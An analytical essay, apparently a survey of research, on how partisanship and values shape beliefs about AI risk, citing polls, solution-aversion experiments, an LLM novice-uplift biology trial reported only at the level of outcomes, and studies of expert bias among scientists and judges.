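Democrats and Republicans tend to do different work, which could affect their views of AI. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) examines this using survey data from Gallup's panel of American workers. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans said they used AI frequently at work.

The difference was no longer statistically significant once the two economists accounted for education. When they also compared people in the same occupations and industries, Republicans used AI slightly more than Democrats. Democrats are more likely to have degrees and to work in offices where AI is useful, which can explain the original difference without either party having a principled attitude to using AI.

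Bloom and Makridis found no significant party difference through 2025 in how likely workers thought AI was to displace them. By the first quarter of 2026, a gap of 4.2 percentage points had appeared that education and occupation did not explain. Bloom and Makridis suggest that beliefs may be starting to diverge faster than people's circumstances.

A gap of that size in a single quarter is weak evidence of a partisan divide, but Annenberg's spring survey also found one, with 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans worried about losing their job or hours to AI. If two accountants at similar firms now expect different things from the same software, their work cannot explain the difference.

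### Why stable values cannot explain the reversal

The gap between the parties in worry about AI moved by 21 points in five years, from 14 points in one direction in 2021 to 7 in the other. Values change too slowly to explain this shift on their own, so something else must have changed.

People may have changed party and kept their opinions about AI. For this to explain the whole shift since 2023, about one in ten Republicans, all worried about AI, would have had to swap parties with about one in ten Democrats, all unworried. Some worried Republicans have no doubt left their party, but it is hard to believe that so many did in three years, or that everyone who switched fit this pattern.

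Party cues can change much faster than values. Trump has made American leadership in AI a priority, resisted slowing its development and called warnings about it a hoax. Many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres in 2026. A voter who had never thought much about AI could learn her party's position from this. The people whose views changed, liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans, generally follow politics more closely than moderates do, so they should have noticed these cues first.

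Opinions of particular companies changed in a similar way. In a Harris poll on corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gap for Anthropic, a rival developer, was only 1 point. The administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (Washington Times, 2026). Republicans who generally think well of AI companies may have been less sure about one that their president was punishing. However, the poll had not covered Anthropic before, so it is not known whether the dispute changed its score.

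Values could still matter despite the reversal, because what AI stands for may have changed while people's values stayed the same. In 2021 a conservative could easily see AI as the work of liberal companies in California, a possibility that Castelo and Ward raised. By September 2026 the heads of several such companies were signing an agreement with Trump at the White House. A person who distrusts whatever the other side is building could have feared AI in 2021 and welcomed it in 2026 without changing their values. Kahan explains the two vaccines in the same way. The reversal is evidence against the simpler claim that being an individualist or an egalitarian is enough to determine what someone thinks of AI.

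### Trust in government and changes in AI

The presidency also changed parties between the earlier and later polls. People who trust the authorities to catch a dangerous product have less reason to worry about it, even if no politician has told them what to think. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) found that the share of Republicans with a good deal of trust in federal agencies rose from 26% to 49% between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. The party gap in confidence in AI reversed over almost the same period.

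Other polls fit this explanation. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). The figures for the European Union were 33% and 54%, so Democrats were suspicious of their own country's regulators rather than of regulators in general. In Annenberg's spring survey, Republicans were more likely to expect AI to improve government services than to harm them, while Democrats expected the reverse by two to one. These answers presumably reflect opinions about the government as much as about AI.

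The timing of these changes helps only a little in explaining them. Trust in the administration cannot explain the 4-point fall in Republican concern between 2023 and 2024, because a Democrat was still president, but a change that small could be partly due to chance. All of the increase in Democratic concern came after Trump returned to office, when his statements about AI and his control of the agencies could both have had an effect.

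A change of president would help to show whether Democrats' worry about AI comes from party cues or from low trust in government agencies. If a Democrat took office and praised AI as warmly as Trump has, Democrats should become less worried under either explanation. If the new president warned about AI instead, party cues should keep Democrats worried, while greater trust in the agencies should make them less so.

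AI has also changed, and people may have noticed. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year. Better systems and well-publicised accidents are good reasons for anyone to worry more, but on their own they should move both parties in the same direction, as the arrival of ChatGPT did. To explain why Republicans became less worried, one has to add that they heard different news, trusted different sources or cared about different consequences, such as Chinese competition instead of layoffs, though none of these differences requires bias.

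Question wording explains many of the differences between pollsters, but not this reversal, because Pew has tracked the same answer throughout. Expressive responding could still contribute to it, now that people associate AI with a president.

### Where voters did not follow the cue

Polls taken at different times cannot show that cues from party leaders caused the change in beliefs. Researchers could test this directly by telling some randomly chosen people what their party's leaders think about AI, telling others nothing, and then asking everyone how dangerous they believe AI is.

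The closest experiment measured voting preferences rather than beliefs about AI risk. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws. Each respondent was told that a local candidate, randomly described as a Democrat or a Republican, held one of three positions on AI, and said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Both Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Although Trump supported limiting state regulation of AI, Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about it, and those in several strongly Republican states opposed it.

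So Republican voters did not simply adopt the president's position. But the experiment measured support for candidates, and people can support a candidate who favors strict liability without believing that AI is especially dangerous. The same survey also showed respondents statements about AI from well-known people, including Pope Leo, a Republican senator and Trump's AI adviser, but removed the names to keep the answers unbiased. Including the names for half of the respondents would have tested how much they affected opinions of AI itself.

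Data centres are the clearest case of voters ignoring a party cue. Trump strongly supported them and told Americans who did not want one that they were choosing squalor, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Yet Republican opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 39% to 54% between Annenberg's two surveys in 2026, while Democratic opposition rose from 57% to 69%. Most people in the second survey had also answered the first, so a change of sample probably doesn't explain the increases. In November, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

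Kahan argues that an ordinary person's mistaken beliefs do that person no harm. This does not apply to data centers, because someone who is wrong about one nearby may end up with noise and higher electricity bills. The argument fits AI misuse better, as it does climate change. Many Republican candidates also distanced themselves from Trump's position as the election approached, so their voters were hearing more than one cue from the party.

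Neither party has yet persuaded the public that it can be trusted with AI. When NBC asked in March 2026 which party would handle AI better, 20% chose the Republicans and 19% the Democrats, and a third said neither was doing a good job. In April, a Fox News poll put the Democrats ahead by 51% to 46% (Fox News, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). By September, a New York Times and Siena poll gave Republicans a small advantage (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). AI also mattered little to most people's votes. A Republican pollster found that it was the main influence for about 1% of voters (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

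People are likely to hold loose opinions about a subject that few of them vote on. Among those who answered both Annenberg surveys, which were only about four months apart, the correlation between their two predictions of AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers. Many people were evidently still making up their minds, and cues from leaders could influence them more than they would influence voters who settled their views on guns decades ago.

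Data from other countries would help to show how much of this is due to American politics. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada on what AI would do to jobs, prices and product quality. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that the answers fell into four types of belief, which were related to people's existing political preferences. People who saw AI as a threat wanted to slow or prevent job losses, while the more optimistic preferred to pay for retraining. The survey covered a single period, so it cannot show whether Canada's parties have changed sides as America's have. Canadians hear about the same models and accidents, but Trump is not their president, so a yearly Canadian series like Pew's would help to show how much he matters.

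## Does a view on central control shape beliefs about misuse and defence?

General polls about AI cannot show whether people doubt the danger of misuse because they oppose central control. Such doubt would be an example of solution aversion, in which disliking a remedy makes people doubt the problem. Researchers have looked for solution aversion in opinions about climate change, crime and disease, where they can vary the proposed remedy while keeping the problem the same.

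### One problem, different remedies

*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reported four studies, three on environmental science and one on crime. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. Some then evaluated a policy of government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, while others evaluated a free-market approach, such as new green technology.

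Duke Today (2014), the news service of the psychologists' university, reported that 22% of Republicans who read about regulation believed temperatures would rise by at least the amount in the statement, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. Democrats' beliefs did not depend on which policy they read about, perhaps because neither offended them.

Everyone had read the same forecast, and its accuracy doesn't depend on whether a carbon tax is a good idea. In the crime study, people on the other side of politics reacted similarly. When the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control played down how often violent break-ins happen.

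A gap of 33 percentage points is suspiciously large. Duke Today reports that the researchers wanted larger samples and more specific methods, and small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. Climate Advocacy Lab, which advises campaigners, summarises reviews in which climate messages changed, on average, the equivalent of one mind in 43. Most of those messages were not about remedies, but the comparison suggests that a few lines of text seldom change the views of a third of their readers.

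Later researchers have mostly adapted the idea instead of repeating the original experiment. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, describes a study co-authored by Graham Dixon of Ohio State University in which conservatives became more accepting of climate change after reading about free-market solutions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an experiment with 438 Americans found that conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of the disease when the text emphasised government regulation. Liberals were less willing to support emergency authorisation of vaccines when the text emphasised market solutions, but this is a view about policy and does not show that they doubted the danger.

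Other results are less encouraging. In another American experiment, four positive ways of presenting action on climate change had little or no effect on whether people believed in climate change. *Controversy matters* tested whether readers trust a scientist less when he recommends something contentious. In an opinion article about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change, the scientist either gave only information or also recommended a remedy, which was controversial in some versions.

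After finding errors in their data, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2019) reported in *Correction* that a controversial remedy lowered the scientist's credibility by 0.38 points for flu, raised it by 0.26 points for severe weather, and made almost no difference for climate change. These are averages over all readers, so a loss of trust among people who disliked the remedy could have cancelled out a gain among people who liked it. The study measured trust in the scientist, and a reader can distrust him and still believe the problem is real.

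Distrust of the source could also help explain Campbell and Kay's result. A Republican who reads about warming and then about a carbon tax may suspect that an environmental campaigner wrote the whole text, and so give the forecast less weight. This inference about the source may be reasonable, but it would look the same in the data as solution aversion. Some people seem to adjust their belief in a problem to suit the remedy, but it is unclear how many do so or how often they do it because they dislike the remedy itself.

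### What each commitment should lead people to believe

Solution aversion implies that people will doubt AI dangers that justify a remedy they dislike and readily accept those that justify one they like. Central control makes most sense if AI greatly increases malicious users' ability to do harm and attackers have the advantage over defenders. Wide access makes most sense if that increase is small and defenders have the advantage, or if whoever controlled the technology would abuse it.

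The predictions below assume that a libertarian wants a minimal state, an egalitarian wants power and wealth spread more evenly, and a statist wants a strong state with broad authority. They come from solution aversion rather than Kahan's scales, which fit these labels imperfectly.

| Commitment | Misuse uplift | Offense-defense balance | Abuse by governments | Abuse by companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
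| Libertarian | Small | Favours defenders | Likely | Unlikely if companies compete; no clear prediction if the state licenses them |
| Egalitarian | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Likely |
| Statist | Large | Favours attackers | Unlikely | Likely without state supervision |

Licensed companies are hard to classify for libertarians, who may see them either as private firms or as an arm of the state. The predictions about statists depend on the government wanting to restrict AI. If it instead promotes open-weight models to strengthen national industry, statists have a motive to believe those models are safe.

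Egalitarians have reasons both to support and to oppose restricting AI to prevent misuse, because restrictions may protect the public but leave the technology with a few rich companies. How they view government abuse depends on whom they expect the government to use AI against, so an egalitarian who pictures a health service using it will be less suspicious than one who pictures the police.

This uncertainty makes egalitarians an unusually useful group to test. If solution aversion shapes their beliefs, the same evidence of misuse should persuade them more when the remedy is a public agency than when it is a private oligopoly. Researchers would have to make that prediction in advance, because otherwise they could explain any result by deciding afterwards which of the two motives had been stronger.

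The two columns on abuse are less informative than the others. Many people are libertarians because they think governments abuse power, so if libertarians expect such abuse, that would not show that their values had distorted their beliefs. Questions about uplift and the offense-defense balance are different, because whether a chatbot can help a beginner grow cells, or help a hospital repair its software, does not depend on how large the state should be. If libertarians and statists disagree about those questions after seeing the same evidence, something other than logic connects their politics to their answers, but it could be their experience or their sources rather than their values.

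Researchers could also ask people about several uses of the same AI model. An opponent of central control may describe a model as too weak to help a terrorist but powerful enough to let anyone who monopolises it become a tyrant. A supporter of central control may expect the model to be able to guide a beginner through making a virus but not a technician through repairing a computer. Neither position is contradictory, because the tasks differ. A survey could match the tasks more closely and test whether people's estimates of the model's ability still depended on who benefited.

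### The nearest evidence

A limited search found no survey or experiment that relates political values to beliefs about misuse uplift, open-weight models or the offense-defense balance. Such a study may exist, but without one the predictions in the table are untested.

The survey closest to this question measured beliefs about the likelihood of misuse but did not test whether values influenced them. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) had American voters and AI experts rate the likelihood and seriousness of 18 scenarios separately. A separate likelihood rating is better than a measure of worry, since people can be very worried about something improbable. Voters who thought misuse was more likely also tended to think geopolitical risks and financial meltdown were more likely. Experts treated the likelihoods of different risks as more independent.

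The voters' answers don't fit well with the idea that people see AI policy mainly as a choice between terrorists and tyrants. If people saw it that way, we would expect those who thought misuse likely to play down political dangers. But some people are more anxious than others about everything, which would raise all their estimates and could hide a trade-off.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and centralisation of power second, at 23.5%. If the experts had picked at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk.

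The totals do not show whether the same experts chose both. If the two choices were unrelated, about 6% would have done so. The limit of three choices would itself reduce the overlap, since someone who picks weapons has only two left. A lower figure would therefore not necessarily mean that people who worry about misuse dismiss the danger of concentrated power. The study also did not relate the answers to political values.

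Palm and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which Americans who trusted technology corporations more also preferred to let the companies regulate themselves. These people may simply expect the companies to behave, rather than care much about liberty or equality in the abstract. If so, their view of who should control AI follows from a factual belief. In their own survey, Palm and colleagues treated a preference for precaution as a source of worry about AI, but becoming alarmed about AI may also lead a person to favour precaution.

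None of this research shows that a preference about central control changes what people believe about misuse or defence. One survey measures beliefs about misuse without testing values, another ranks misuse against concentrated power without measuring beliefs about either in detail, and the research on trust mostly concerns policy.

### The novice laboratory trial

The evidence on misuse uplift is not yet decisive, which leaves more room for values to influence beliefs about it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused, and people on both sides can find support in its results.

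In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but involved a virus not known to cause disease. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Nobody taught them the procedures, and they had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

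The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous requests. These participants could also use the internet. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
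| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three. Only the last difference in the table was statistically significant. People with AI also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner on average, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

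So few people finished the core tasks that Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5%. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered, although that comparison is based on nine successes.

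Nine successes are too few to settle much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled a beginner's odds of success.

A simplified calculation shows how far the main result should change someone's mind. Suppose AI either adds nothing or doubles the odds of completing the core tasks. The observed result, four successes with AI and five without, is about 2.4 times as likely if AI adds nothing. Someone who initially saw a 20% chance of doubling should lower that to about 9%, and someone who started at 80% should lower it to about 62%. Both should worry less, but they would still disagree widely without either having made a mistake. People with AI mostly did better on the other tasks, which would move both estimates back up a little.

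### How each side can read the trial

A supporter of wide access can fairly say that in mid-2025 AI did not turn beginners into virologists. Nearly everyone failed at the core sequence of tasks, with or without AI. The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences, and their users asked for the right materials no more often than the internet group did. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do laboratory work teaches things that written instructions do not.

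These results don't show that AI adds nothing. The trial would usually have missed a doubling, and the later estimate is compatible with an effect of that size. The popularity of YouTube also doesn't show that it is more dangerous than AI. The participants with AI could watch YouTube too, so the trial compared AI plus the internet with the internet alone.

A supporter of central control can fairly say that the results lean toward some benefit from AI, and that the participants may not have used the models as well as they could have. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to it. The models are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst the most advanced AI could do.

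The estimate of 1.42 describes success at a typical laboratory task and is compatible with no benefit, so it does not show that AI makes a biological attack 42% more likely. The trial simplified some of the procedures, and participants did not have to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, all of which somebody planning an attack would have to do. The trial also included no experienced biologists, who might gain more or less from AI than beginners do.

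People who dislike both readings can cite a different study. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and often brought them near or above the level of human experts. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, so it isn't directly comparable with the laboratory figure of 1.42, which is a ratio of success rates. As a ratio of success rates, the improvement was about 3.5, which is still much larger than in the laboratory.

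The two results are compatible, because answering a question about growing cells is different from keeping cells alive. They support different policies only when combined with a judgement about whether attackers are limited mainly by knowledge or by practical skill. Someone who thinks the main limit is knowledge will give more weight to the computer tasks than to the laboratory results, and someone who thinks it is practical skill will do the reverse. Which limit matters more is a factual question, but neither study answers it, so people can choose the answer that supports the policy they already prefer.

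People may also discount the trial because they distrust its funders. These were the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, which supports work to prevent pandemics. Each had a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design. Someone who suspects AI companies of wanting reassuring results may disregard the main finding, and someone who suspects biosecurity groups of exaggerating may disregard the later estimate. The registered plan and the blind assessment of samples are good reasons not to disregard either result.

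The trial also measured something close to beliefs about uplift, which is rarely done. Between the second week and the eighth, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping. Access to AI was assigned at random, so prior politics are unlikely to explain the divergence. It seems to have come from using AI or struggling without it. Beliefs about uplift can evidently respond to experience, at least among people who spend eight weeks working in a laboratory.

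These studies do not measure the offence-defence balance. No participant tried to detect an outbreak or develop a vaccine, so even an exact figure for misuse uplift would not show whether defenders gain more from the same models. A libertarian and a statist could agree that AI makes a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed and still disagree about whether it helps attackers or defenders more. Because there is less evidence about defence, their beliefs about it may depend more on their values than their beliefs about uplift do.

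### The missing experiment

Researchers could test for solution aversion by giving all participants the same evidence about misuse and varying only the proposed remedy. A few weeks beforehand, they would measure each participant's values, estimates of misuse uplift and the offense-defense balance, and trust in relevant institutions. The trust questions could follow Bullock and colleagues, who separated trust in government, trust in AI companies, and trust in the technology itself.

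Participants would then read a short, balanced summary of the novice laboratory trial. One group would read nothing more. The others would also read about a possible response:

- a public agency keeps the most capable models and decides who may use them;
- a few supervised companies keep them;
- anyone may download them, and the government pays for better defences.

The descriptions would need to make the three responses sound equally effective and equally expensive. Participants should also know that the researchers chose at random which response to show them. Otherwise they might take a drastic response as a sign that the danger is serious, and raise their estimates of misuse.

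Next, everyone would estimate how many beginners out of 100 would complete the core tasks with today's best AI, and how many without it. They would also say whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the first year if a new model could find flaws in hospital software. Both questions must specify that the present rules stay in force. Otherwise, someone who expects central control to work may give a low estimate of misuse because she assumes it has already reduced misuse. Questions about policy preferences would come last.

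The four explanations of why values and beliefs match predict different results:

| Explanation | Does the remedy change estimates of misuse? | What else should happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Values distort beliefs | Yes, estimates are lower when people dislike the remedy | The change remains when people earn money for accuracy |
| Beliefs produce the policy preference | No | Earlier estimates predict which policy people prefer, and new evidence changes both |
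| Shared sources and trust produce both | No, if the source stays the same | Estimates depend on trust, and change when the source changes |
| People state beliefs they do not hold | Yes | The change shrinks when people earn money for accuracy |

To test the role of sources, the researchers could tell some participants that a government laboratory ran the trial and others that an AI company paid for it, provided that both statements were true of the evidence they used. Somebody unconnected with the trial should propose the remedy. If the scientists who ran the trial called for licences, participants who opposed licences might trust them less, and the researchers could not separate that distrust from solution aversion. Campbell and Kay's experiment may have had the same problem.

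Researchers could pay for accuracy before anyone knows the true answers by asking participants to predict the result of a laboratory trial that is about to begin, then rewarding the most accurate participants when it ends. If the remedy had a smaller effect when participants were paid, that would not prove that the unpaid answers were insincere, since payment may also make people think harder.

More than one explanation could be right. Suppose libertarians and statists differ by 40 points in their estimates before the experiment, and changing the remedy moves each group by 5. Solution aversion would be real, but the measured effect would account for only a small part of the disagreement. The rest might come from reading different sources, from sound reasoning based on different experience, or from years of earlier solution aversion that a few minutes of reading could not undo. People who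 follow the AI debate already know which policy each kind of evidence is supposed to support, so the experiment would be a fairer test of the theory if many participants were new to the subject.

The number of participants a study needs depends heavily on the size of the expected effect. If about half of a group accepts that the danger is real, researchers need about 36 people for each of two remedies to have an 80% chance of detecting a 33-point difference like Campbell and Kay's. They need about 390 per remedy to detect a 10-point difference, and about 7,200 to detect a difference of one person in 43 (about 2.3 points). Detecting a 10-point difference separately among libertarians, egalitarians and statists, with three remedies and a control group that reads about none, would require about 4,700 people in total. The Institute for Family Studies surveyed more people than that for its experiment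 on candidates and AI, but recruiting enough consistent libertarians and statists would take some effort.

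## Are experts and advocates less affected than the public?

Governments ask specialists how dangerous an AI model is. Specialists know the evidence better than the public, but knowledge alone may not protect their judgement. Kahan's 2012 survey found that Americans who knew more science disagreed more about climate change. Researchers have studied whether values and institutions influence specialists in several fields outside AI, and have found a different answer in each.

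### Scientists and low doses of radiation

Large doses of radiation cause cancer, but the effect of small doses is hard to measure, and scientists have argued about it for decades. Shrader-Frechette (2001), in *Radiobiological Hormesis, Methodological Value Judgments, and Metascience*, observed that military and industrial scientists tend to accept the claim that low doses are harmless, while medical and environmental scientists tend to reject it.

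Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006), in *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, found a similar division in a postal survey. One group of 872 people worked at four American national laboratories, two of which do research on nuclear weapons. The other 865 belonged to a network run by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long raised alarms about nuclear technology. All of them had a master's degree or a doctorate. They read about three possible relationships between low doses and cancer:

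- below some threshold, radiation does very little harm;
- harm is proportional to the dose, however small the dose is;
- small doses do more harm than their size would suggest.

The threshold was the most popular answer in both groups, but 70.2% of the laboratory scientists thought it most likely to be correct, compared with 47.7% of the Union's members. So people with advanced degrees answered a factual question differently depending on their organisation.

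Membership may not have caused the difference. A scientist who already thinks radiation is dangerous has a reason to join the Union and avoid a weapons laboratory. The two groups also had different training. Life scientists made up 29% of the Union's members, while at least 86% of the laboratory staff were engineers or physical scientists. *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists*, a survey of researchers in Colorado and New Mexico, found that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear technology than physical scientists did. It also found that women saw more risk than men, which differences in scientific training did not explain.

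In 2005, a National Academy of Sciences committee concluded that the evidence had strengthened the case that radiation causes harm in proportion to the dose. That was not the most common answer in either group. Critics of nuclear power had complained beforehand that the selection of nominees for the committee was biased against them.

Barke and colleagues were mainly interested in what people thought safety rules should assume. Leaving out those who didn't know, 53.1% of the laboratory scientists and 50.2% of the Union's members chose a more cautious relationship than the one they thought most likely. Fewer than 1% chose a less cautious one. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that a threshold exists may reasonably want rules that allow for the 40% chance that it doesn't, so the more cautious choice isn't necessarily a bias.

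Values predicted who was most cautious. Egalitarians were more likely to want rules based on the third relationship, even when they thought another was more likely to be correct. Left-right ideology did not predict the choice, although the researchers had adjusted for opinions on the environment and on who should bear risks, which overlap with ideology. Together, the values, opinions and personal characteristics explained only about 17% of the variation. The team published a later version as *Reconciling Scientists' Beliefs about Radiation Risks and Social Norms* (2007).

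A survey that asks experts only about AI rules could make them seem to disagree about the facts when they don't. For example, two biologists may agree that a model probably adds little to a terrorist's abilities, while one of them wants rules that assume it adds a great deal.

### Seventy-one teams with the same data

Scientists' values could also affect their results. Borjas and Breznau's *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026) examines an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams received the same data and were asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, each researcher said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

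The teams produced 1,253 estimates, which ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The average was 0.014 for teams that favoured immigration and −0.019 for teams that opposed it, where zero means immigration has no effect. This small difference grew to 0.085 after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, skills, experience and academic disciplines. A difference of 0.085 would move a team from the 16th percentile of the adjusted estimates to the 63rd.

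They traced about two-thirds of the difference to five decisions about how to analyse the data. The researchers had many defensible analyses to choose from, so the difference could arise without anyone falsifying anything. However, other participants who judged the methods without knowing whose they were gave lower marks to teams with strong views on either side than to moderate teams.

The result may not be reliable. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but attributed the main result to a coding error, which in effect excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted it. When they corrected the error, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. According to a blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, each of the four teams was the only one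 in its academic discipline category. Adjusting for a category with only one team fully accounts for that team's result, so the team no longer affects the estimate for ideology. The post adds that the critics tried 84 versions of the analysis and found no significant effect in 81.

Borjas and Breznau deny that they made any coding error. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), they stand by their conclusions and point out that they had already acknowledged the small sample. An earlier analysis of the same experiment found no effect of ideology, but it adjusted for the decisions each team made. Borjas and Breznau reasonably argue that if ideology works through those decisions, adjusting for them hides its effect.

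Even so, a result that depends on how one classifies four teams is weak evidence. It is also unclear which result a supporter of immigration would want. A reader of the blog post remarked that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for welfare.

Borjas and Breznau describe two older experiments that avoid some of these problems by varying only a study's conclusion. In one, psychologists reviewed a manuscript that reported either higher or lower well-being among student activists than among other students. Left-leaning reviewers rated the manuscript more highly when it reported higher well-being among the activists. In the other, Norwegian researchers thought a fictitious study was better designed when its conclusion suited the left. Like the people who judged Kahan's fictional scientist, these reviewers may have given lower ratings because a conclusion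 surprised them, rather than because they were biased.

### Judges deciding legal questions

Kahan himself has found professionals who resisted the influence of their values. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, gave legal problems to 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. In one problem, people had left reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, and participants decided whether this broke a law against depositing junk or debris. The people were helping immigrants in some versions and were construction workers in others, a distinction the law did not make.

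Among the public, 77% of hierarchical individualists found a violation when the containers belonged to people helping immigrants, but 41% did when they belonged to construction workers. For egalitarian communitarians, the figures were 52% and 74%. The effect was similar but smaller in a second problem, about a police officer who leaked information to a family-planning centre that either supported or opposed abortion rights, depending on the version.

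| | Average effect of a congenial outcome | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 points | ± 6 |
| Judges | −5 points | ± 12 |

The effect is the change in a person's chance of finding a violation when that verdict suits their worldview rather than offends it. For judges, the estimate was slightly below zero, and the margin of error rules out a bias of more than about 7 percentage points. Lawyers also showed no sign of the effect. Law students showed it only a little less strongly than the public.

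Like the public, the judges divided by worldview when asked about climate change and legalising marijuana. Kahan and colleagues conclude that people learn from legal training and experience which features of a case matter, and that the resulting resistance to bias does not extend beyond their expertise. The lawyers' results suggest that this resistance does not depend on the habit of impartiality that judges acquire on the bench.

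This is fairly good evidence that professionals can set their values aside, but the researchers could not randomly assign people to become judges. Besides having more experience, judges and lawyers differ from students in age and in having stayed in the profession. They also know that the politics of the parties should not affect the verdict, so they may have been careful to give answers that looked impartial.

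If Kahan is right, how far one can trust an AI specialist depends on the question. A security engineer who judges whether a repair closes a flaw in hospital software uses skills she has practised, and she soon learns if she was wrong. Nobody has had that kind of practice and feedback in predicting whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI over the next ten years, so her training may protect her from political bias on that question no better than a judge's training protects him on climate change.

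The nearest comparison within AI is a 2021 survey of Georgia Tech students, whose values predicted their support for AI despite their technical education. But support for a technology is a policy preference, and many of the students had barely begun their careers. A study more like the one of judges would measure the worldviews of experienced biosecurity and software specialists, then have them assess evidence about misuse inside and outside their own field.

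### What AI experts say they disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sorts the reasons experts give in public arguments about AI by type. Language models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects, along with the premises supporting each one, from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews that are often about science and technology. The models labelled every premise as a claim about present facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value.

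About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise the speaker had not stated. The models filled in the missing premises that each argument needed to make sense. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented.

The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for claims that could not both be true. Koçak and colleagues concentrated on root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. If people disagreed equally often about every kind of premise, each kind would make up the same share of disagreements as it does of premises. The table compares the two shares, leaving out definitions:

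| Type of claim | Existential risk: disagreements | Existential risk: premises | Jobs: disagreements | Jobs: premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% | 37.8% | 29.0% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% | 47.8% | 18.9% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 15.8% |

On both subjects, speakers mostly disagreed about how AI will develop and what it will cause. They often mentioned present facts but argued about them much less, and few of their disagreements came from values.

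In disputes over AI companionship, causes were still the largest category, at 42.3%, but about a third of the disagreements concerned values, and both values and definitions came up more often than expected. Eugenia Kuyda, who makes companion software, argued that it can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her results, but he thought contact with other people was better. With only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the subject, however, the higher rates of disagreement over values and definitions were not statistically significant.

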